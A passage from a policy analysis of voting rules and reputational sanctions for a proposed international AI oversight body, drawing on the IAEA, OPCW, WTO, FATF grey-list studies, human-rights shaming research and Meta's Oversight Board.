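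| FATF: decisions of its plenary meeting | Consensus, meaning that no member maintains an objection | None | In principle, one determined member |
| UN Security Council: sanctions | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Does not count towards the nine, but is not a veto | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven members |
| WTO: adopting a dispute ruling | Takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it | None | Only all the members together |

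Consensus is attractive because governments are more likely to carry out a decision they have accepted. The OPCW tries to get this benefit without letting one objector block a decision. Its negotiators expected that some disagreements could not be resolved, as the disarmament website The Trench notes, and provided for a majority vote in those cases. The prospect of a vote also gives a government that knows it would lose a reason to accept a compromise during the 24 hours beforehand, whereas under pure consensus it can wait.

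Members also need to know which majority applies. If OPCW members disagree over whether a matter is procedural or substantive, they must treat it as substantive unless two-thirds decide otherwise, so a bare majority cannot pass a sanction by calling it procedural. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, however, a simple majority is enough unless the question is on a short list of exceptions, which the board can extend by simple majority. An AI treaty would do better to state the majority needed for each sanction, because members who argue about the category during a case will know which answer helps their side.

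### How the count can decide the case

On 7 April 2022, the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions (UN News, *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council*, 2022). Another 18 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* treat members who abstain as not voting, so the 93 votes in favour were 79 per cent of the 117 cast, well above the required two-thirds.

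The states in favour were also only 48 per cent of the UN's members. If the rule had required a majority of the whole membership, the motion would have fallen four votes short. If abstentions had been counted in the total, support would have been 53 per cent and the motion would again have failed. The result depended on doubtful governments abstaining rather than voting no, since 23 of the 58 abstaining states could have defeated the motion by opposing it.

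Some of those states had a serious objection. A UN commission of inquiry was still investigating the alleged violations, and Senegal's delegate said the resolution anticipated the commission's findings. The United Arab Emirates asked for due process, and both countries abstained. Kazakhstan also wanted an investigation first but voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text to Suspend Russian Federation from Human Rights Council*. Although the three governments had much the same worry about procedure, only Kazakhstan's vote made the resolution harder to pass under the Assembly's rule.

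The IAEA board's votes on Iran show the same effect in a smaller body. In June 2025, the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The table compares this vote with an earlier one, reported in USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, and two later ones. In all four votes, one or two of the 35 members did not vote.

| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast | Share of all 35 members |
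|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 91% | 57% |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 54% |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 88% | 60% |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 66% |

The figures for June 2026 come from Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear*, and those for September from Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. All four resolutions would have passed even if the board had needed two-thirds of the votes cast. None would have passed under the OPCW Executive Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members. On a board of 35 that means 24 votes, so the September resolution, which reported Iran to the Security Council, would have failed by one. *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that one member missed that vote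 over unpaid dues. Under an all-members rule, its absence would have had the same effect as a vote against.

There is a good case for leaving abstentions out of the count. Members who are absent or undecided then cannot block a decision. Small states can also abstain to avoid offending a powerful neighbour. China's delegate may have had this in mind when he complained in 2022 that the Assembly was forcing countries to choose sides. But the body can then impose a heavy penalty with the support of fewer than half its members, which the offender will certainly point out.

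The European Parliament's double test addresses that problem with moderate drawbacks. It requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The Iran resolution of June 2025 would have met both conditions, the second by one vote. Russia's suspension would have met only the first.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule people would choose for a group if they did not yet know which side of its future votes they would be on. Such people would weigh two drawbacks. The first is the harm the group may do them by deciding against their wishes. This is greatest when any single member can decide for everyone, and it disappears under unanimity, because any member can then block a decision. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision.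 This grows with the size of the majority required and rises steeply near unanimity, where the last few members can demand concessions in return for agreeing.

The best threshold minimizes the combined total of the harm to those who lose the vote and the effort of reaching agreement. It need not be one-half, and it varies with the kind of decision. The more a decision can hurt those who lose the vote, the larger the majority should be.

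A body that judges breaches has to take into account the harm that continues while its members negotiate. If a developer's agents are still running without permission on other people's networks, a week of negotiation could do more harm than an unjustified order to switch them off for a few days. But when the body is deciding whether to bar the developer from a market for two years, a mistake would do much more harm than another week of negotiation.

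The argument fits AI badly in one respect, because governments already know which side of a case they are likely to be on. In 2022, Cuba's delegate warned other countries of the South that "tomorrow it could be any of our countries", which is the kind of uncertainty Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. With AI, however, Kenya and Norway can be fairly sure that few cases will concern a frontier developer of their own, while the United States and China can be just as sure that most will concern one of theirs. The two powers therefore have reason to insist on a rule close to unanimity, and the other countries have reason to resist it. A single threshold would probably satisfy neither side. Negotiators would have more to trade if they set different thresholds for mild and severe measures.

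### A model with fifteen voters

A simple calculation shows how much protection each extra vote required adds. Suppose a council of fifteen is voting on a censure, a formal statement that a named party has committed a breach. Each member votes independently, with a probability of voting "breach" of 0.8 if there was a breach and 0.2 if there was none.

The probability that exactly *j* of the fifteen vote "breach" is C(15, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *j*), where *p* is 0.8 or 0.2 and C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of fifteen. The chance of a censure is the sum of these probabilities from the required number of votes up to fifteen. The last two columns of the table each change one assumption. In the second-to-last column, four allies of a guilty party vote no whatever the evidence. In the last column, four rivals of an innocent party always vote yes.

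| Votes needed | Guilty party censured | Innocent party censured | Guilty party with four allies censured | Innocent party with four rivals censured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 10 of 15 | 93.9% | 0.01% | 32.2% | 1.2% |
| 12 of 15 | 64.8% | 0.0001% | 0% | 0.02% |

A simple majority works very well when members are impartial. Raising the requirement from eight votes to ten removes a small risk to the innocent, but increases the share of the guilty who escape from under 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

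Partisan members change the odds of a wrong verdict. A guilty party with four allies on the council has about a two-thirds chance of escaping conviction under a two-thirds rule, and is certain to escape if twelve votes are needed. An innocent party with four rivals has a one-in-six chance of being convicted under a simple majority, but only about one in eighty if ten votes are needed. The right threshold therefore depends on which kind of bias drafters expect to be more common. A large American developer would have both allies and rivals on any council that included America's partners and China.

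The model's serious weakness is its assumption that members vote independently. Members read the same report, belong to the same alliances and hear from the same lobbyists, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose that in one case out of ten all fifteen members follow the same lead, which is right 80 per cent of the time. An innocent party then faces about a 2 per cent chance of censure when ten votes are required, nearly two hundred times the figure in the table. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because all fifteen members vote wrongly when the lead they follow is wrong. A better protection is to improve the evidence they share, through a sound investigation, a proper hearing for the accused and perhaps a second opinion from experts who did not write the first report.

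The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The model is more reliable about the effect of a fixed bloc, because four votes that never change are unavailable to the other side however the other members behave.

### Making interested members stand aside

If four allies can save a guilty party from censure, the direct remedy is to bar them from voting in that case. If the body then requires two-thirds of the remaining eleven members, eight votes are enough, and the chance of censuring a guilty party rises from 32.2 per cent to 83.9 per cent. An innocent party judged by those eleven has a 0.02 per cent chance of censure.

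The rule has to exclude the four states that stand aside from the total used to calculate the majority, as well as from the vote. If ten votes were still needed, a state that stood aside would hinder the case as much as one that voted no. The OPCW's Executive Council counts its majority from all 41 members, so in a body like that a duty to stand aside would achieve nothing unless the drafters also changed the count.

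Existing bodies vary in how strictly they stop members from judging their own case. Russia voted on its own suspension in 2022. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force. Under the EU treaties, the accused state does not vote in Article 7 proceedings or count towards the total.

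Under Article 7, only the accused state stands aside, and the remaining states must agree unanimously on the decisive finding against it, so a single ally can block it. After the procedure began against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, each government signalled that it would protect the other, and the EU never made the finding against either. It therefore never reached the next step, suspending a state's rights, which requires a large majority but not unanimity. In a body that decides unanimously, a duty to stand aside has little effect unless it also applies to the accused member's allies.

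Allies are hard to define in law, however. Almost every government trades with the United States or China, so a rule that excluded all their trading partners would leave almost no one to vote. A rule that excluded only the accused's friends would leave its rivals voting, which the model shows is dangerous. Drafters can write a narrower test based on facts that a clerk could verify. An accused state would not vote, nor would the home state of an accused developer or any government that owns shares in that developer. Governments with looser ties would keep their votes, and the threshold would have to allow for some partisan votes among them.

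Washington would find this rule hard to accept, though it would lose less than it seems. A home state that rejects a finding can still decline to enforce it. A vote on the finding would add the power to stop the body from declaring that a breach had occurred.

### What happens when no majority forms

Under most rules, a failed vote favors the accused. A tied proposal fails on the IAEA's board. In the General Assembly, members vote again within 48 hours of a tie, and a second tie counts as a rejection. Once the IAEA's board rejects a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree. The delay keeps a minority from bringing the same motion every week. But a developer can release several models in four months, so an AI body should at least allow a new vote when new evidence arrives.

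The drafters can also let a measure go ahead unless members stop it. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adoption required a consensus that included the loser. The WTO's founders replaced this with *reverse consensus*, under which a ruling takes effect unless everyone agrees to reject it. Since the winning side would have to agree too, the adoption of rulings became practically automatic.

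The United States found another way to block WTO rulings. Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body still required ordinary consensus, and the American government refused to approve new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A government that loses a case can now file an appeal that no one can hear, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. Any AI body that adopts a reverse rule would have to protect every step the rule depends on, including the appointment of investigators and appeal judges. A simple safeguard would be to let judges stay in office until their successors arrive.

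A reverse rule can also require less than consensus to stop an action. The OPCW's challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop them, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that members have 12 hours to act and must consider the request frivolous, abusive or beyond the Convention's scope. The inspected state would need to persuade 31 of the 41 members in that time. The rule is untested because governments have been reluctant to request an inspection, but on paper it protects the investigators well.

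Under a reverse rule, the investigators' finding of breach would stand unless, for example, ten of the fifteen members rejected it. In the model, a guilty party with four allies would then escape only 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent under the ordinary two-thirds rule. But if the investigators had wrongly accused an innocent party, the members would fail to overturn the finding 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with a 0.01 per cent risk of censure under the ordinary rule. A reverse rule moves power from governments to investigators. It suits decisions that the body can later correct, such as opening an inquiry, better than ones that could ruin a company.

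### Weighted votes and votes for companies

If every state had an equal vote, a hundred governments without a frontier AI developer could outvote the two that have nearly all of them, and those two might never join on such terms. Weighting votes can persuade a powerful state to join, but often by giving it a veto. The International Monetary Fund, which faces a similar imbalance, bases votes largely on financial contributions. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, and since the most important decisions require 85 per cent, it can block them alone.

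*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American policy organisation Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a forum under the G20 in which AI developers above a certain level of computing power would be full voting members. States together would hold twice as many votes as companies, to keep governments dominant. Each state's share of those votes would follow the number of qualifying companies it has, with a minimum of one vote per state.

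In a hypothetical body of 20 states and ten companies, six of the companies are American, three Chinese and one French. Under the formula, the United States would have six votes, China three, and France and the other 17 states one each, for a total of 27. The companies would share half that number, 13.5, or 1.35 each if split equally. The American government and the six American companies would then hold 14.1 of the 40.5 votes, or 35 per cent. If they voted together, they could block anything that needed a two-thirds majority, even though governments as a whole would outvote companies two to one.

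Members of SCSP's forum would agree on standards for national regulators to apply and would review one another's regulators, but they would not judge breaches. Companies have a reasonable claim to a voice in that work, because they know what is technically feasible and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Their claim is much weaker when the vote is on whether a particular company broke a rule, because every other company voting would be a competitor that might gain from a conviction or a developer that feared the same charge later.

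Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* gives equal representation to states, companies, researchers and civil society. The organisation would license the interfaces through which customers' software reaches high-risk models, and it could remove violators from the register. States could veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement, so no government could block a particular decision against its own developer. Companies would help regulate the interfaces but could not define the categories of risk alone.

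Bayer's division between standards and enforcement is the most useful idea in either proposal. A government can defend its basic interests when the rules are written, but it gives up the power to intervene in cases against a named party. Bayer does not say what majority would be needed to remove a developer. If each of the four groups held a quarter of the votes and removal required two-thirds, companies could block it with about a third of the votes in any other group, which might come from researchers funded by the industry. Drafters who like her structure could let all four groups vote on technical standards and give companies only a right to be heard in cases of breach.

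### Matching the majority to the sanction

The IAEA already requires larger majorities for more serious decisions. A simple majority of its board can find a state in non-compliance, but suspending a member requires two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference, where all members sit. An AI body could apply this principle to more kinds of decision, and could also change how votes are counted.

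Investigators should not need a vote to request documents and access. They would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop them, as with challenge inspections. If requests needed the council's approval, allies of the accused could block an investigation before it began.

Emergency orders to contain a danger must be issued quickly, so a simple majority of the votes cast on a small council should be enough. The order should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless members hear from the developer and then renew it by a two-thirds vote. Those who want to keep the restriction would then need better evidence than they had when it was imposed.

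A simple majority of votes cast is also right for censure, with the accused and its home state not voting. The model's 16.1 per cent risk to an innocent party with four rivals applies only if the investigators have found that party in breach. If they wrongly accuse one innocent party in ten, the combined risk is about 1.6 per cent, provided that the rivals cannot influence the investigation. The body can also withdraw a censure, though this would not undo all of the harm to the party's reputation.

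Heavy fines, exclusion from members' markets and the suspension of a member state require the double test of two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all members entitled to vote. Abstentions count here partly for a practical reason. A state that abstains on a censure loses nothing if the censure passes, but exclusion works only if members close their own markets, and a government that would not vote for it is unlikely to enforce it vigorously. If 48 per cent of members support a ban, the developer can keep selling to the other 52 per cent.

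Requiring unanimity would be too strict even for the heaviest of these sanctions, because one member protecting the accused could block them, as happened under Article 7. The IAEA's experience suggests that requiring two-thirds of all members, as the OPCW council does, would also be too strict. Four IAEA resolutions on Iran in a little over two years each won more than 85 per cent of the votes cast but would have failed under that rule.

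The treaty also needs a threshold for lifting a sanction. If lifting one takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of members can keep a company or state under sanction long after it has corrected the breach, which leaves offenders little reason to reform. A simple majority should be able to end any sanction once the investigators confirm that the breach is over.

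## Censure and public listing

Censure is usually the first sanction an international body can use, because it doesn't require a court, customs officers or help from the developer's home state. It is a *reputational sanction*, which works only if customers, investors, staff, peers or governments react to the published information.

The table lists five forms of criticism, from mildest to strongest, with terms an AI body could adopt for each. Only the last three are public.

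| Form | Who issues it | What the text contains | The party's reply | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | Head of investigations | The duty, the facts, the correction wanted and a date | Goes on the confidential file | Investigators confirm the correction in writing |
| Confidential rating before peers | Expert reviewers, at a closed meeting of chief executives | A grade on a common scale, with reasons | The chief executive answers in the room | A better grade at the next review |
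| Published finding | Investigators | The duty, the standard of proof and all evidence that is safe to release | Appears beside the finding | Stays on record, with a dated note once the breach is over |
| Named censure | Member states, by vote | The finding, the conduct condemned and the result of the vote | Appears as an annex | Members withdraw it by simple majority |
| Standing list | Member states, on the investigators' advice | The breach and a numbered list of remaining actions, each with a deadline | Appears beside the entry and changes at each review | Inspectors verify the actions, and the entry comes off |

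Private letters let a developer correct a mistake without alarming its customers, but they also let officials hide a serious breach. The body could guard against this by publishing the number of letters it sends each year and the full text of any letter whose deadline passes without a correction.

Unlike a censure, a published finding needs no vote, so the public can read what the investigators established even if the members cannot agree on a censure. Printing the developer's reply beside the finding is fair to the developer, and it also commits the company to a version of events that later evidence may contradict. A developer should not be able to delay publication by failing to answer in time, and the finding would then appear with the space for the reply left empty.

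### Nuclear operators' closed ratings

American nuclear operators have used confidential ratings for decades. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The public never sees the grades, but INPO's president presents them at a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to sit among peers who know it. The industry's mutual insurer has also considered the grades when setting premiums.

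Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this pressure. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect until the federal regulator acted. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the owner's two most senior executives soon left. The industry's safety record improved during the 1980s, but federal regulation also became stricter, so Rees's history cannot show how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

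The operators cooperated because a serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, and because they rarely competed for the same customers. The first reason applies only partly to frontier developers, since a scandal at one may send its customers to another. They would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their laboratories. An AI body could adopt the closed meeting, but it would need its own reviewers. It should use ratings for the quality of a developer's precautions, not for a breach that outsiders need to know about.

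### How the grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, keeps the best-studied public list. Countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to correct them go on its "grey list". Countries that do not cooperate, or make too little progress, go on its "black list", and FATF asks other governments to impose extra checks or countermeasures on them.

A country gets plenty of warning before it is listed. A team of about five experts from other countries visits for about ten working days, and FATF's members discuss its report at least 27 weeks later. According to *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025), from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, the country then has a year of observation, during which it receives help. FATF updates its lists every February, June and October.

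Each entry in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists the date of the government's commitment, any progress and the actions that remain. In February 2026, Monaco had two actions left, both about imposing tougher penalties, and Lebanon had ten. The entries do not include the governments' replies. A country that faces no immediate deadline can put off reporting. Haiti and Syria did this, so FATF reprinted their old entries with a warning that they might be out of date.

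To leave the list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its plan and then pass an on-site visit, as FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024, judged its plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026, and removed it on 30 October after the visit. Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left on the same day.

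Most listed countries eventually reform. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112, of which 85 (76 per cent) had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. Some would presumably have reformed without being named, and FATF decides what counts as reform. A country can also pass new laws and prosecute more people without reducing how much money criminals launder.

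### What listing costs a country

Two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) produced what they believed was the first estimate to cover every kind of capital flow. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 from 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the list. They estimated an equation of the form

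*y* = α*d* + β*x* + μ + ε

where *y* is the capital flowing into a country as a share of its GDP, *d* equals 1 around the time of listing and 0 otherwise, *x* stands for other influences, μ for the country's usual level and ε for whatever is left over. The coefficient α is the estimated effect of listing.

The control variables, *x*, are hard to choose because countries with weak financial controls may lose investment for reasons other than being listed. The paper started with 2,842 candidate variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. It used lasso, a statistical technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction, once to find the variables that predict capital flows and again to find those that predict listing. It kept every variable selected in either search.

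Listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 4 per cent of quarterly GDP. In an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter, the total loss would be about $760 million for each affected quarter.

That figure may be high. The period around listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. The estimate also depends on the length of the period counted around the announcement. It was 7.6 per cent with three quarters on either side, but 4.8 per cent with one. Some of the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found little or no effect, but one group found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, and another study found that bank inflows fell by around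 15 to 16 per cent.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), found a smaller effect. This Inter-American Development Bank working paper covered 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same imaginary economy. A test for a sudden break at the date of publication found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of the data came from a proprietary source, which makes the work harder to check. The data also covered only formal channels, so money that moved through informal dealers or cryptocurrency would appear as a loss. Still, the two studies agree on the direction of the effect, and the newer one includes more listed countries.

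FATF does not ask anyone to withdraw this money. It tells banks that a grey listing does not call for extra checks on every customer, and it discourages them from cutting off whole groups of customers. But many banks use software that assigns each country a risk level. When the list changes, the software can lead them to ask more questions, lower limits or end their relationship with a local bank. American law does not require these steps for every customer linked to a listed country (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026), but banks that fear penalties for handling dirty money may take them anyway. Some governments also give the lists legal effect. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) notes that the EU and the UK use them for their own purposes.

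The issuer of a list cannot control how severe the punishment is or when it ends. Lagarda and Verastegui found that after a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, probably because banks are slower to rebuild relationships than to end them. The losses were also concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria to reduce the pressure on the least developed countries and focus on countries that pose greater risks to the financial system (FATF, 2024). An AI list could be similarly uneven, ruining a small developer while barely affecting a large one.

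### How a finding would cost a developer money

No bank acts as an intermediary between a frontier developer and its users, so an AI body would have to identify the people whose reactions might matter and give each of them a reason to react.

Listing is more likely to put pressure on a developer through business customers than through individual ones. A hospital or bank that uses a model from a developer the body has listed may have to explain that choice to its own regulator after an accident, whereas someone using a chatbot at home would not. Insurers could charge more or refuse cover, both for the developer and for companies that rely on its models. To price the risk, they would need a specific finding, such as a failure to monitor agents during tests, because they could not estimate the likely size of a claim very well from "inadequate safety culture".

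Investors would care if a breach threatened future sales or made lawsuits more likely. The Oversight Board reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the Board argues that it should present its annual report to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting. The article cites a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal accountability for risks to society had steadier share prices. That is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both. But the proposal would cost little, and an AI body could require a censured developer to send the text of the censure to its directors and investors.

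Staff can also put pressure on a developer, because experienced researchers are scarce and can find work elsewhere. They would learn things from a published finding that their managers might not tell them. But employees who own shares lose money when the company's reputation suffers, so drafters should not count on many resignations.

National regulators could react most strongly, by treating a finding as grounds to open their own cases. Members could agree in advance that their regulators must at least consider doing so. A finding would then start a domestic process even in a country whose government had voted against censure.

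One objection is that a developer with growing demand can ignore censure and listing. Customers may have no better product to turn to, and investors may forgive a lot while sales are rising. The Just Security article gives an example. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a central pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Yet many people were praising the company at the time for resisting the US Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

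The objection is largely right about ordinary consumers. It is weaker for businesses with legal duties of their own, which may stop using a product even if they like it. The grey list worked because banks had something to lose, not because it persuaded the public to shun a country. If insurers, regulated customers and national authorities have no duty to consult the AI body's list, a popular developer can probably ignore it without much harm.

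A censure could increase the offender's sales. If the body announces that a model can break into well-defended networks, some buyers will take that as a recommendation, and some investors and armed forces may too. The body can reduce this risk by writing about the developer's conduct. Statements such as "The developer ran agents without the monitoring it had promised" or "The developer reported the incident 29 days late" do little to promote the model. Technical detail about what the model can do belongs in a confidential annex for member states. This approach will not help much when an attack has already been widely reported, as with Hugging Face, but it would at least avoid adding an official endorsement.

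### Naming and shaming governments

Research on human rights gives less reason for confidence than research on the grey list. Emilie Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3, with one point each for public criticism by Amnesty International, by the magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She looked at what governments did the following year, controlling for their past conduct, wealth, population, wars and type of government.

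Killings, torture and other forms of political terror did not generally fall after criticism. On a scale from 0 to 2, torture rose by an average of 0.047 for each additional source of criticism, and disappearances rose by 0.029. Both increases are small but statistically significant. Protection of political rights, such as fair elections, tended to improve, though the change was not significant in the main model. Neither democracies nor countries that had ratified the relevant treaties responded better than others.

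Critics may have targeted governments whose conduct was already getting worse, which would make criticism look harmful even if it wasn't. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with a second statistical method, but warned readers to treat its results on terror with particular caution. Her findings are therefore better evidence that shaming often fails to stop violence than that it causes more.

Her explanation is still useful for AI. Some leaders can pass an election law more easily than they can control every police officer. Others make a visible reform and use violence to cancel out its effect. A censured developer could do something similar by appointing a safety committee and publishing a longer report while still running its agents without enough monitoring. Censure should therefore specify the correction and how inspectors will check it, because a vague demand such as "improve governance"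 encourages the developer to make whichever visible change is easiest.

Later scholars have not settled when shaming works. Snyder (2019) called the evidence mixed and the theory behind it weaker still. An essay in Public Seminar argues that the result depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. When the American senator Ted Cruz proposed naming the street outside China's embassy after a Chinese dissident, some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's address "Snowden Street". A Chinese motion to censure an American developer might draw a similar response in Washington, and an American motion against a Chinese developer might do the same in Beijing. It would help if the case came from investigators and if some of the accused state's partners voted for the motion.

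### What AI companies do when nobody checks

The closest thing to a test of public promises in AI is a study of the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that made them on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024.

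The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers gave a point only for public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Some of the 16 also develop few models of their own. The scores do show that an outsider often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, since the White House had set up no system for checking.

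Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, with a public report after, for example, six months. An international body could receive the sensitive evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusion, so that outsiders could tell a company with excellent but secret security from one with none.

Private organisations also publish scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked independent experts to grade eight developers for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. None received more than a C+ overall or more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems as capable as people. The best overall grade in the previous edition, published that July, was also a C+. Journalists and investors can easily compare such grades,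 but they reflect the graders' view of good practice rather than a finding of breach, and a developer can dismiss them by disputing the criteria.

Public accusations have the same weakness when nobody has the authority to rule on them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made in Seoul the year before. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published the model's safety information weeks later. The company had labelled the early version experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. The dispute depended partly on whether an experimental release counts as a release. Nobody had the authority to settle that question, so readers had to choose between the politicians' account and the company's. An international body could have settled it in its rules, or ruled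 on it within weeks.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running attempt to hold a technology company to account through published decisions. Meta created it after a series of scandals, including one over Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Its roughly 20 members decide whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has agreed to follow their decisions. They also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly.

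*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Partial adoption can mean very little, and the Board has an interest in appearing influential.

In the Lawfare podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino says that before joining the Board he asked repeatedly whether its rulings would be binding. He now thinks its non-binding recommendations have mattered more. Many of the binding rulings corrected obvious mistakes that Meta would have reversed anyway, while the recommendations dealt with the causes of those mistakes. For example, after a case about an altered video of Joe Biden,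 Meta began to label manipulated media.

Requiring a public response to recommendations therefore seems worthwhile, even if the recommendations aren't binding. Meta's Oversight Board strengthens this requirement by tracking what Meta does with each recommendation and publishing the results. An AI body could give a developer 60 days to accept each recommendation or explain why not, and then report whether the developer made the changes it promised. Missing the deadline would be a breach that could be established without expert judgment.

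However, the Board is a poor precedent for relying on companies to volunteer. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied it, said on the same podcast that several other platforms had considered similar boards and decided against them because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's had. Yoshino expected AI companies to wait for a large crisis too. Meta is also still the Board's only funder. A developer's duty to answer should come from a treaty, national law or a contract, and the industry levy that pays for auditors could also cover this work.

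### When censure is repeated

Censure can lose its force through repetition. Hafner-Burton points out that Amnesty International issued more than two dozen news releases condemning Israel in 2000 alone, and that the UN and the press also criticised the country, all with no apparent effect. If an AI body censured the same developer every few months, customers would soon stop paying attention, and the developer would learn that it could withstand another censure.

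FATF has had some trouble enforcing its deadlines. In its February 2026 list, it told at least five countries, including Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, that all their deadlines had expired, and encouraged them to finish their plans as soon as possible. When those three left the list in October, The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that they had completed their plans "within agreed timeframes". FATF may have granted extensions in between, but if it moves deadlines without publishing a reason, other countries are unlikely to worry about missing theirs.

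FATF's warnings stay credible mainly because it can escalate. In October it told Vietnam to make tangible improvements by February 2027, or it would consider next steps. It gave Myanmar, already on the black list, the same date and threatened countermeasures. Listing also remains rare enough to be newsworthy. In June, FATF (2026) added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. The October removals left 18 countries on the list.

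An AI body could write this kind of escalation into its rules, so that it never censured a party twice for the same uncorrected breach. The first censure would set a deadline, perhaps 90 days. A developer that missed it would go on the standing list without another vote, unless members agreed to a published extension. If the developer was still listed after a second deadline, a proposal for a fine or exclusion from members' markets would go on the agenda automatically, and the developer's allies would have to vote against it in public to stop it.

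## Fines, exclusion and orders to stop

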